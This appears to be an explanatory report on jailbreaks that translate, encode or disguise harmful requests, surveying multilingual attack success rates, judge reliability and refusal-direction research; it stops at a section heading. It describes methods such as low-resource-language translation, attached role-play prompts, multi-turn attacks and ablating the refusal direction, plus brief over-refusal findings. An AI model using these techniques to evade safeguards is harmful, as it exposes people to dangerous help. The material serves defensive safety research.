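# Translation-based and reasoning-requiring jailbreaks, and whether reasoning about intent defends against them

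## What are these jailbreaks, and what do they have in common?

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Before releasing these models as assistants, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. A *jailbreak* is an input written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines this slightly more formally. The attacker has a prompt P that the model should refuse, submits an altered prompt P′ through the ordinary chat window, and succeeds if the reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P.

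The jailbreaks in this report change the form of a request but keep its meaning, while some others rely on role play or elaborate instructions. For example, the harmless question "How long should I boil an egg?" becomes "Wie lange muss ich ein Ei kochen?" in German, which anyone who reads German can answer at once. In a cipher, it becomes a string of characters with no visible connection to eggs, which the reader has to decode before answering. It can also be split into a riddle, with one line about the thing a hen lays, another about cooking in hot water, and a last one about how many minutes the thing needs. Each line is readable, but the reader has to combine them to work out the question.

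The meaning and the answer stay the same throughout, but the question takes more work to recover. The *underlying request* is the question that remains once the translation, encoding or disguise is removed. An attacker replaces the egg question with a request that the model would normally refuse. If the model can recover that request, but its refusal training works only on the plain English version, the attacker gets an answer.

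### How a model learns to refuse

After pretraining, its first and largest round of training, a model predicts text and has no particular habit of declining requests. It picks up that habit in a later, much smaller round. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT.

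The recipe starts with imitation. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce answers like them (this is *supervised fine-tuning*). Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate *reward model* to predict the rankings. The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Last comes reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the assistant towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is, in slightly simplified notation,

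$$E\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model after the imitation step, and $z$ is ordinary pretraining text. Only $r$ reflects the contractors' preferences. The other two terms keep the model near where it started. The $\beta$ term penalises it for drifting from $\pi_0$, and the $\gamma$ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well.

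InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first. To get refusals, developers add harmful prompts to the training data and reward answers that decline them. Either people or another model can judge which answer is less harmful. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), a model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers fine-tune on the rewrites. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human rankings of harmlessness.

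A model can refuse too often as well as too rarely. Bai and colleagues' earlier assistant often declined to answer controversial questions because the people rating it had rewarded evasive replies. *Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request because it looks harmful, and developers train against it too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its models, describes pairing harmful prompts with "borderline" ones, which closely resemble them but deserve a helpful answer.

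Safety training of this kind makes a model likely to decline inputs that resemble its training examples, most of which were in plain English. InstructGPT's data was over 96% English. The imbalance has lasted. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English. Even data that nominally covers other languages can be thin. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 datasets and traced some supposedly native-written material to machine translation from English. They found no native-written material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Meta's team reported from its experiments that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer to other languages".

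### Two ways for the training to fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that later work still uses. One is *mismatched generalization*, which occurs because pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does. A model can therefore learn to read a language or decode a cipher without ever being shown a refusal in it. The model answers harmful requests written that way because its habit of answering generalizes further than its habit of refusing.

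InstructGPT gave an early hint of how such a gap opens. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained very few of them, and they welcomed this as a sign that the model had generalised the idea of following instructions. This generalisation helps with the egg question, but it also provides half of what a jailbreak needs when the question is harmful.

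A more capable model can be less safe against these jailbreaks because it can understand the disguised request. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and submitted them in encoded form. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read them: 91% of its replies were unclear and 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read them, and its *attack success rate* (the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer) was 34%, compared with 3% for the same prompts in plain English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that the success rate rose from under 1% in English to 79% when an attacker could try several low-resource languages (languages with little text in the training data, such as Zulu), and they explained the increase the same way.

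A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harm, and a *competing objectives* attack uses a prompt that makes these goals conflict. The prompt needs no unusual notation. Typically the attacker adds innocent-looking rules about the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. One such set of rules got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 25% of the 32 prompts. When the researchers reversed the rules and changed nothing else, the figure fell to zero, which is decent evidence that the rules caused the harmful answers. Wei and colleagues traced the problem to the formula above, since a model whose training also rewards staying close to its earlier version will sometimes sacrifice safety to do so.

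Translated and encoded requests look like fairly pure cases of mismatched generalization. A *reconstruction request*, whose parts look harmless until the model combines them, probably draws on both mismatched generalization and competing objectives, because it also instructs the model to complete a puzzle. Attackers can also mix the two. The strongest combination that Wei and colleagues tried succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The results for Claude v1.3 also show the limits of patching one attack at a time. It resisted every role-play attack in the set, but each of the 32 prompts succeeded with at least one other method.

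This is the best general account available, and it makes correct predictions about this family of attacks, but saying that the safety training didn't reach that far describes a failure more than it explains the mechanism inside the model. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they called their confirmation indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the account as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds its experiments on the same framework.

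As a remedy, Wei and colleagues argued for *safety-capability parity*, meaning that a model's safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model itself. A filter can't flag a message it can't decode, but a model that answers an encoded request must have recovered its meaning in some form, so perhaps the model could do the checking.

### Recovering the request and knowing the purpose

A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes to itself before its answer, and a *reasoning model* is one trained to write a long chain of thought first. If a reasoning model decodes an encoded request in its chain of thought, the request then appears in plain words, the form that its safety training covers best, and the model has another chance to refuse. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, targets this stage by teaching a model to reason over written safety rules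 before it replies.

More reasoning can plausibly help a model recover the request, which is a task with a right answer. But knowing the request does not settle the user's *purpose*, meaning what the person wants the answer for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which o3 received a technical question about setting off a small firework charge from a distance. A technician preparing a display might ask it, and so might someone planning to use a bomb. The model answered in full when the wording was dry and resembled a physics exercise, and refused when it was blunter, although both prompts were requests for "the exact same information". Its chain of thought treated the first prompt as a design calculation and the second as a request for help with an explosive or incendiary device.

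o3 understood the undisguised request both times, but its guess about the person asking changed. If somebody translated the question into Zulu, a capable model could translate it back, and the question would still fit the technician and the bomber equally well.

People have the same difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. More recently, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays fixed and the wording makes the purpose benign, ambiguous or malicious. Across 20 models, the share of sets on which a model stayed safe in all three versions was consistently lower than its average safety suggested. Even a defence that uncovered every disguised request could therefore still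 misjudge the purpose behind it, so it helps to consider the two problems separately when judging what reasoning achieves.

### How researchers count successes

Nearly all the evidence on these attacks consists of attack success rates, which require a person or a program to judge whether each attack succeeded. Wei and colleagues read the replies themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, without grading whether the answers were accurate. Reading replies by hand is slow, so many studies use an automatic judge.

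One way to judge whether a jailbreak worked is to search the reply for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and isn't a block or error message from the provider. This rule is instant and free, but it counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and a refusal in unexpected words as a jailbreak. The usual alternative is a second language model, either a classifier with a fixed list of harms or a general model with grading instructions.

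These choices change the measured success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one attack. Human labels put the success rate at 4.2% for the older model and 5.0% for the newer. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them ranked the models in opposite orders. One had failed to flag many replies to requests for fake news, and the other had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Even with a single judge scoring from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point. All eight judges did find a second attack far stronger.

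*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects cases where even large differences in success rate depend on the judge. On one jailbreak, phrase matching gave a success rate of zero for every model, while another judge gave up to 43% for GPT models. In a different study, a rule-based judge scored Claude Haiku at 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40%, but a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, scoring them at 64% and 36%.

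Translated and encoded requests make it even harder to judge whether a jailbreak worked. A list of English refusal phrases won't match a refusal in Zulu, and under the word-matching rule, a model that fails to decode a message and replies with gibberish counts as jailbroken. The "unclear" label is therefore especially important for this family. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand because the replies were themselves encoded and full of errors.

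## How often does translating a request get past safety training?

Plain translation is the easiest attack in this family to measure, because the attacker changes only the language. The best-known figure is the 79% from Yong and colleagues. They used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, into twelve languages and sent the results to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They then translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand, as Wei and colleagues had done, into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. The table shows English and seven of the twelve languages. Its last column leaves out the unclear replies.

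| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear | Harmful share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% | 1% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% | 1% |
| Hindi | 6.54% | 91.92% | 1.54% | 7% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% | 14% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% | 47% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% | 49% |
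| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% | 76% |

Hmong looks much safer than Zulu in the first column mostly because the Hmong requests confused GPT-4. It refused fewer than one in twenty of them. In the unclear replies, GPT-4 repeated phrases or wrote nonsense, took the "script" in a request for a hacking script to be a stage play, explained only what a virus is, or just named the language and translated the message into English. If GPT-4 had understood the remaining Hmong requests and answered them in the same proportion, Hmong would have been the most dangerous language in the test. It is far from certain that it would have done so, since the requests it did understand may not be typical of the rest. Yong and colleagues also didn't establish whether the confusion came from bad machine translation or from GPT-4's weak grasp of Hmong.

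### An attacker who tries several languages

No single language reached 79%. That figure counts a request as a success if it worked in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. How much should trying four languages help? Suppose that success in one language had no bearing on success in another. The chance that at least one works would then be

$$1-(1-0.5308)(1-0.4308)(1-0.2885)(1-0.1596)\approx 0.84$$

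At the other extreme, if the other three languages worked only on requests that had already worked in Zulu, the combined rate would stay at 53%. The measured 79.04% is far closer to the 84% expected if the languages were independent. Failures did overlap somewhat, since 109 requests failed in all four languages and independence would give about 83, but a request that failed in Zulu still had a good chance of working in one of the others. The unclear replies are probably part of the reason, since a request that came out garbled in Hmong could come through intact in Scots Gaelic. The four mid-resource languages (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew) overlapped more. Their combined rate was 22%, compared with the 29% expected under independence.

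The combined rate is the right one for judging deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one answer, machine translation costs almost nothing, and an attacker who gets a refusal or gibberish can switch languages. Making four attempts instead of one raises any attack's success rate, but that explains little of the 79%, since four attempts in high-resource languages (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi) succeeded on only 10.96% of the requests.

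The harmful answers counted here aren't necessarily useful. Yong and colleagues compared the replies to translated requests with those from a popular English role-play jailbreak, which succeeded on 55.77% of the same requests, and found the role-play answers more detailed. They suspected this was because GPT-4 writes better in English.

### Plain translation and translation with a jailbreak attached

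A second test, published soon afterwards, produced figures for plain translation that look far lower. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English into nine languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 5.96% of the translated requests on average, and to 10.16% in the three languages they classed as low-resource. Other researchers later used MultiJail to test whether stating the user's intention first makes a model safer.

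This was the same version of GPT-4 that had answered 53% of the Zulu requests. But the two studies mostly agree on the five languages they share. The attack success rates, with Yong and colleagues' figure first, were 13.3% and 12.7% in Bengali, 3.7% and 3.5% in Arabic, and 2.7% and 3.5% in Chinese. Italian was low in both studies. They differed most on Thai, at 10.4% and 5.1%. The studies disagree more about what "low-resource" means. Deng and colleagues applied the label to Bengali, Swahili and Javanese because each makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. Yong and colleagues put Bengali in their middle group and kept the label for languages such as Hmong and Guarani. An average for "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the languages included.

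Deng and colleagues also tested a stronger attack, which added an English role-play jailbreak from a public website to the translated request. The two attacks produced very different results. In the table, "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5.

| Requests in | ChatGPT, plain | ChatGPT, jailbreak attached | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, jailbreak attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 72.06% | 0.95% | 28.25% |
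| Swahili | 7.94% | 83.49% | 6.35% | 43.49% |
| Bengali | 28.25% | 83.17% | 12.70% | 38.41% |
| Average of nine languages | 10.19% | 80.92% | 5.96% | 40.71% |
| Any of the languages | 44.76% | 99.37% | 27.30% | 79.05% |

With the jailbreak attached, ChatGPT answered 72% of the requests in English, so translation added only about nine percentage points on average. For GPT-4, it added about twelve. The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages also nearly disappeared, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the attached instructions dominated the models' decisions. The bottom right figure, 79.05%, happens to be almost identical to Yong and colleagues' 79.04%, although only Deng and colleagues' attack includes a role-play prompt.

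Translation can also make an attack less effective. When the researchers translated the jailbreak prompt as well as the request, the average success rate against ChatGPT fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They think ChatGPT understood too little of the instructions to follow them. Requests sent without a jailbreak prompt are short, and machine translation did not weaken the attack for these. They succeeded 11.15% of the time with machine translation and 10.19% with human translation.

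Deng and colleagues tried adding safety training in the missing languages. They had ChatGPT write 50 training examples in English, some harmful requests and some ordinary ones, and translate them into the nine other languages. Fine-tuning on the resulting 500 examples cut the rate for plain translation from 10.19% to 3.95%, and with the jailbreak attached from 80.92% to 60.00%. That so few examples helped so much supports the idea that the original training had neglected these languages. But as the researchers raised the share of harmful requests in the training data from 0% to 100%, accuracy on two ordinary multilingual tests fell from 46.67% to 35.28%. They attribute this at least partly to the curt refusals in the training data.

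### Has plain translation stopped working?

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested plain translation on seven later commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and two versions of Gemini 2. They used Google Translate to translate the MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, translated the results back, and kept the 47 requests that stayed very close to the original English. They read and labelled every reply themselves.

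Only DeepSeek exceeded 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu (about eight requests) and 13.0% in Swahili (about six). Since the filter had removed the worst translations, garbled requests probably don't explain the low rates. Language clearly affected the kind of reply the models gave, with more irrelevant or nonsensical text in some languages than in others. But when Marx and Dunaiski compared harmful replies with all others, the effect of language was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time if language made no difference. Language may still have had a small effect, since English had the lowest rate for every model and 47 requests are too few to settle the matter.

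Marx and Dunaiski conclude that plain translation has become much less effective since 2023, but nearly all of the apparent fall comes from comparing two different attacks. Their starting point, a success rate of 83.49% for Swahili from Deng and colleagues, comes from the test with the jailbreak attached. For plain translation into Swahili, ChatGPT's rate was 7.94% and GPT-4's was 6.35%. DeepSeek's 13.0% would be a small rise from those rates, though with so few requests the difference is weak evidence of a real change.

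The Zulu results are better evidence that models improved. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of Yong and colleagues' Zulu requests. Six of the seven later models gave harmful answers to 10% or less of theirs, and DeepSeek to 17.4%. The two studies used different requests, and AdvBench may be easier to attack in Zulu. But GPT-4 had scored about the same on both sets in most of the languages they share, so the choice of requests alone probably doesn't explain a drop this large.

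### Longer conversations and better translations

The same seven models were much easier to jailbreak when the attacker spread a request over several messages. Marx and Dunaiski started with an existing collection of 537 English conversations in which people had jailbroken a model, and kept the 55 that machine translation preserved best. They sent the messages one after another, in English and in the four African languages. Averaged over the seven models, the attack succeeded in 72.73% of conversations in English, 69.35% in Afrikaans, 62.34% in Swahili, 49.09% in Zulu and 45.71% in Xhosa.

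So on average translation made this attack weaker, and the high success rates came from the conversational method. The comparison favours English, though, because the collection contains only conversations that had already worked in English, which excludes any that failed in English but would have worked in Afrikaans. These averages also don't measure how often an attacker would succeed by trying English first and then switching, the case that mattered most in the GPT-4 experiment.

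Marx and Dunaiski attribute the low Zulu and Xhosa success rates to poor translation. One of their two pieces of evidence is that success rates correlated strongly with how closely the back-translated messages matched the originals (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the measure). But they tested only four translated languages, and the ones Google translated worst also had the least text on the web. A model trained on little Xhosa would struggle with even a perfect Xhosa prompt.

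Second, native speakers corrected the opening message and then carried on the conversation themselves. Success rose by about 12 points in Xhosa and 13 in Zulu, but also by 15 in English, where there was no translation to improve. The speakers could adapt to each reply, while the automated attack sent the next message in a script, and this alone might explain the gains. The speakers also attacked only three of the seven models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant in the automated test. The figures are also unreliable, since the Xhosa success rates for the three models are 56%, 89% and 78%, which can't easily average out to the 58% reported overall.

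Translation quality probably limits these attacks. GPT-4's unclear replies suggest this, as does the drop in success when Deng and colleagues translated their jailbreak prompt. The human sessions can't show how much it matters because they changed both the translation and the attacker's tactics. If it matters a lot, some low success rates in languages like Xhosa reflect requests that the model never properly understood, and those rates could rise as translation software improves.

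### How current models do

All seven of those models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Some test results for newer models appear in system cards, which companies publish alongside models to describe their testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful single-message requests when run without extra instructions, and 99.53% in the consumer app, where it also receives standing safety instructions. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were replies about illegal drugs that discouraged use but still contained too much practical detail.

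The requests were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and Anthropic combined the results into one score, which can hide a high failure rate in one language. If each language had the same number of requests, a failure rate of 5.33% could mean about 5% in all of them, or 37% in one and none in the rest. The second is far-fetched, since an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed minimal differences between the same seven languages. But none of the seven is comparable to Zulu or Hmong, so we can learn little from the score about the languages in which GPT-4 did worst. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, gives a single-message score slightly below that of its predecessor, Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

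Independent tests in 2026 found gaps of very different sizes between English and other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* found that safeguards in other languages tended to lag only slightly behind English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the areas tested. Human labels overrode the study's automatic judge wherever the two disagreed. *LSR*, a benchmark that sends matched harmful requests in English and four West African languages, found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the other four.

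Subtracting those refusal rates from 100% doesn't give an attack success rate, because some replies that aren't refusals are confused or irrelevant rather than harmful. GPT-4 refused 4.62% of the Hmong requests in 2023 but gave harmful answers to only 28.85% of them. Some of the replies that *LSR* counts as failures to refuse could also be confused or irrelevant. This may partly explain why its results look so much worse than Marx and Dunaiski's, as may the different languages and models.

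Success rates also depend heavily on the model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports average attack success rates in low-resource languages ranging from 1.16% to 37.22% across seven openly available models. Because the rates vary so much, a single figure for how well translation works in 2026 would be nearly meaningless.

Automatic judges add uncertainty because they have to read the same languages that the models handle poorly. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares two judges on replies to requests in ten African languages. By the baseline judge's labels, refusal rates for unsafe requests were low in most of the languages and higher for the same requests in English. The researchers' own judge labeled more of the African-language replies as refusals, perhaps partly because it could read long inputs that the baseline judge truncated. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which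 compares refusals in English and Somali without any added attack, guards against judge errors by having a native speaker check a sample of the labels.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, to test whether models refuse less of everything in these languages because they follow instructions badly. The models refused fewer harmful requests in languages that were scarcer in training data, even though signs that a request was harmful were still detectable inside the model. They continued to answer harmless requests.

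A model can even refuse harmless questions more often in some languages than in others. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, GPT-4o declined 2.0% of legitimate questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili. Those two languages accounted for about 14 of its 16 refusals. The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none.

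## Why does refusal weaken in some languages?

Researchers can download Llama, Qwen and Gemma and then read and change the numbers inside each model while it processes a harmful request. A model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable things, such as whether the model is about to refuse.

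### The refusal direction

To find the *refusal direction*, researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

$$r_{i,l}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}x_{i,l}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}x_{i,l}(t)$$

Here $x_{i,l}(t)$ is the activation at token position $i$ in layer $l$ when the model reads prompt $t$. Averaging cancels most of the differences in topic between the prompts and leaves what the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack. Each layer and position gives a different candidate direction, and the researchers keep the one that affects refusals most.

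The subtraction alone finds only a correlation, since the direction might just reflect that harmful prompts mention crimes more often. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) changed the activations to test whether the direction causes refusals. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing once the researchers removed the direction, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Neither change should have had this effect if the direction merely accompanied refusals. The direction may not be the whole mechanism, though. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* cites later studies that found several dimensions involved in refusal, and others that found models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

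### One direction in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, asked whether a model has a different refusal direction for each language. They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by using Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 other languages, with 572 harmful test prompts in each. They translated the models' replies back into English and used WildGuard, an openly available classifier, to classify each reply as refusing or complying. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that three models complied with in seven of the 14 languages.

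| Model | English | German | Arabic | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

The exact rates depend on the judge. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* used the same test prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that Llama refused only 50.5% of the Korean ones, which would put its compliance nearer 50% than 29%.

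Despite these differences between languages, the refusal direction was much the same in all of them. When Wang and colleagues removed the English direction, compliance rose sharply in the other languages. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied with 57% of the prompts, the rate rose to 87%. Removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, bringing compliance close to 90% or higher in the languages where the models had been safe. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

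The researchers also compared the directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. The similarities between languages were consistently high, so the directions were nearly parallel. However, the researchers calculated each direction only from harmful prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse, so this result describes what happens when refusal works.

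Llama refuses in Korean by the same mechanism as in English, but the mechanism fails to trigger for many harmful Korean prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In English, the two form distinct clusters of activations, while in other languages the clusters lie closer together or overlap. The harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the two clusters. When the researchers shifted the activations of those prompts by the average difference between answered and refused prompts, the models refused at least 75% of those prompts in each of the six languages tested.

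### Overlapping signals and weak signals

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how refusal can fail even when the directions are exactly parallel. Suppose the first coordinate measures how strongly a prompt pushes the model towards refusing, and the second represents everything else about the prompt, including its language. In this example, the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 6.

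| Language | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Difference of means | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) | (8, 1), (9, 1), (10, 1) | (7, 0) | 3 of 3 |
| Language A | (1, 5), (3, 5), (5, 5) | (3, 5), (5, 5), (7, 5) | (2, 0) | 1 of 3 |
| Language B | (−2, 9), (−1, 9), (0, 9) | (3, 9), (4, 9), (5, 9) | (5, 0) | 0 of 3 |

All three differences point along the first axis, so the cosine similarity between any two is 1. In Language A, the harmful and harmless prompts overlap. Lowering the threshold to 2 would make the model refuse all the harmful prompts, but also two of the three harmless ones. In Language B, the two groups are separate, but the harmful prompts score too low. Adding 4 to every first coordinate would make the model refuse all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

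Real models could fail in either way. Wang and colleagues support the overlap explanation with a *silhouette score*, which compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one, and is higher when the clusters are more distinct. For Llama, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the other languages. But among those other languages, Yoruba had the highest score and German the lowest, although Llama complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The researchers suggest that the Yoruba points are tightly packed, which raises the score even if the clusters are near each other. If they are right, the score is a poor guide to which languages are safe.

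*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* argues that low-resource languages are mostly like Language B. Aziz, Hanif and Koto extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. They calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each prompt's harmfulness by how far its activation lay along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a more than 85% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen harmless one. (In the example, this chance is 78% for Language A, counting ties as half, and 100% for Language B.) Yet the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and only 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores, often below the range that leads to refusal. Adding the direction restored many refusals,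 but low-resource languages needed a larger amount of it.

This is better evidence than the silhouette scores, which measure distances between whole activations and so fall whenever prompts differ in ways unrelated to harm. But a weak signal doesn't explain every failure. In Amharic, a classifier the researchers built from Qwen's activations recognised 83.6% of the harmful prompts. Even after they added the direction for each of these, more than half of all the harmful prompts didn't lead to a refusal.

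The evidence for a universal refusal direction is also weaker in languages with less text than most of those Wang and colleagues tried. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated their experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model complied with 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised all three rates to 98% or more, so even the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik depended on it. But only the Belarusian direction was parallel to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it in the layer tested, and removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir to 72% instead of raising it. Ivanova concludes that when a model hardly ever refuses in a language, the direction found from that language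 is too weak or noisy to use. The Bashkir and English directions were better aligned in later layers, so they probably share some signal. These results come from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also found that literal translations and culturally adapted versions had similar activations, but both were only weakly connected to the activations behind English safety behaviour. Better wording might therefore not fix this disconnection, though the evidence is correlational.

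### The shortage of safety data outside English

The most likely reason the signal is weaker in Yoruba than in English is that the models' pretraining data contained little Yoruba and their safety training data even less. The amount of pretraining data alone doesn't explain the differences between languages well. Japanese makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl and Thai less than 1%, but Llama complied with 25% of the harmful prompts in Japanese and 10% in Thai. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so researchers can't check how much of each language it contained.

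Counts of published papers give some idea of how much safety research neglects languages other than English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts mention safety, then discarded the 28% that were about something else. All the papers came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where work on many languages is relatively common. Of the remaining papers from 2020, six covered only English and one covered any other language. By 2024 the counts were 118 and 35. The survey describes this as a widening gap, which is true of the absolute numbers, but the share of papers that covered languages other than English rose from 14% to 23%.

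Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. Most other languages appeared only in large multilingual comparisons, and Afrikaans appeared in a single paper that covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. The survey also looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing.

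An average safety score can hide poor safety in one language. In an earlier test in ten languages, also cited in Yong and colleagues' survey, the open model Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored only 18 in Bengali.

Adding safety data may not be enough where pretraining data is also scarce. According to the systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), existing methods mainly improve safety in languages well represented in pretraining.

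### Repairs that involve no reasoning

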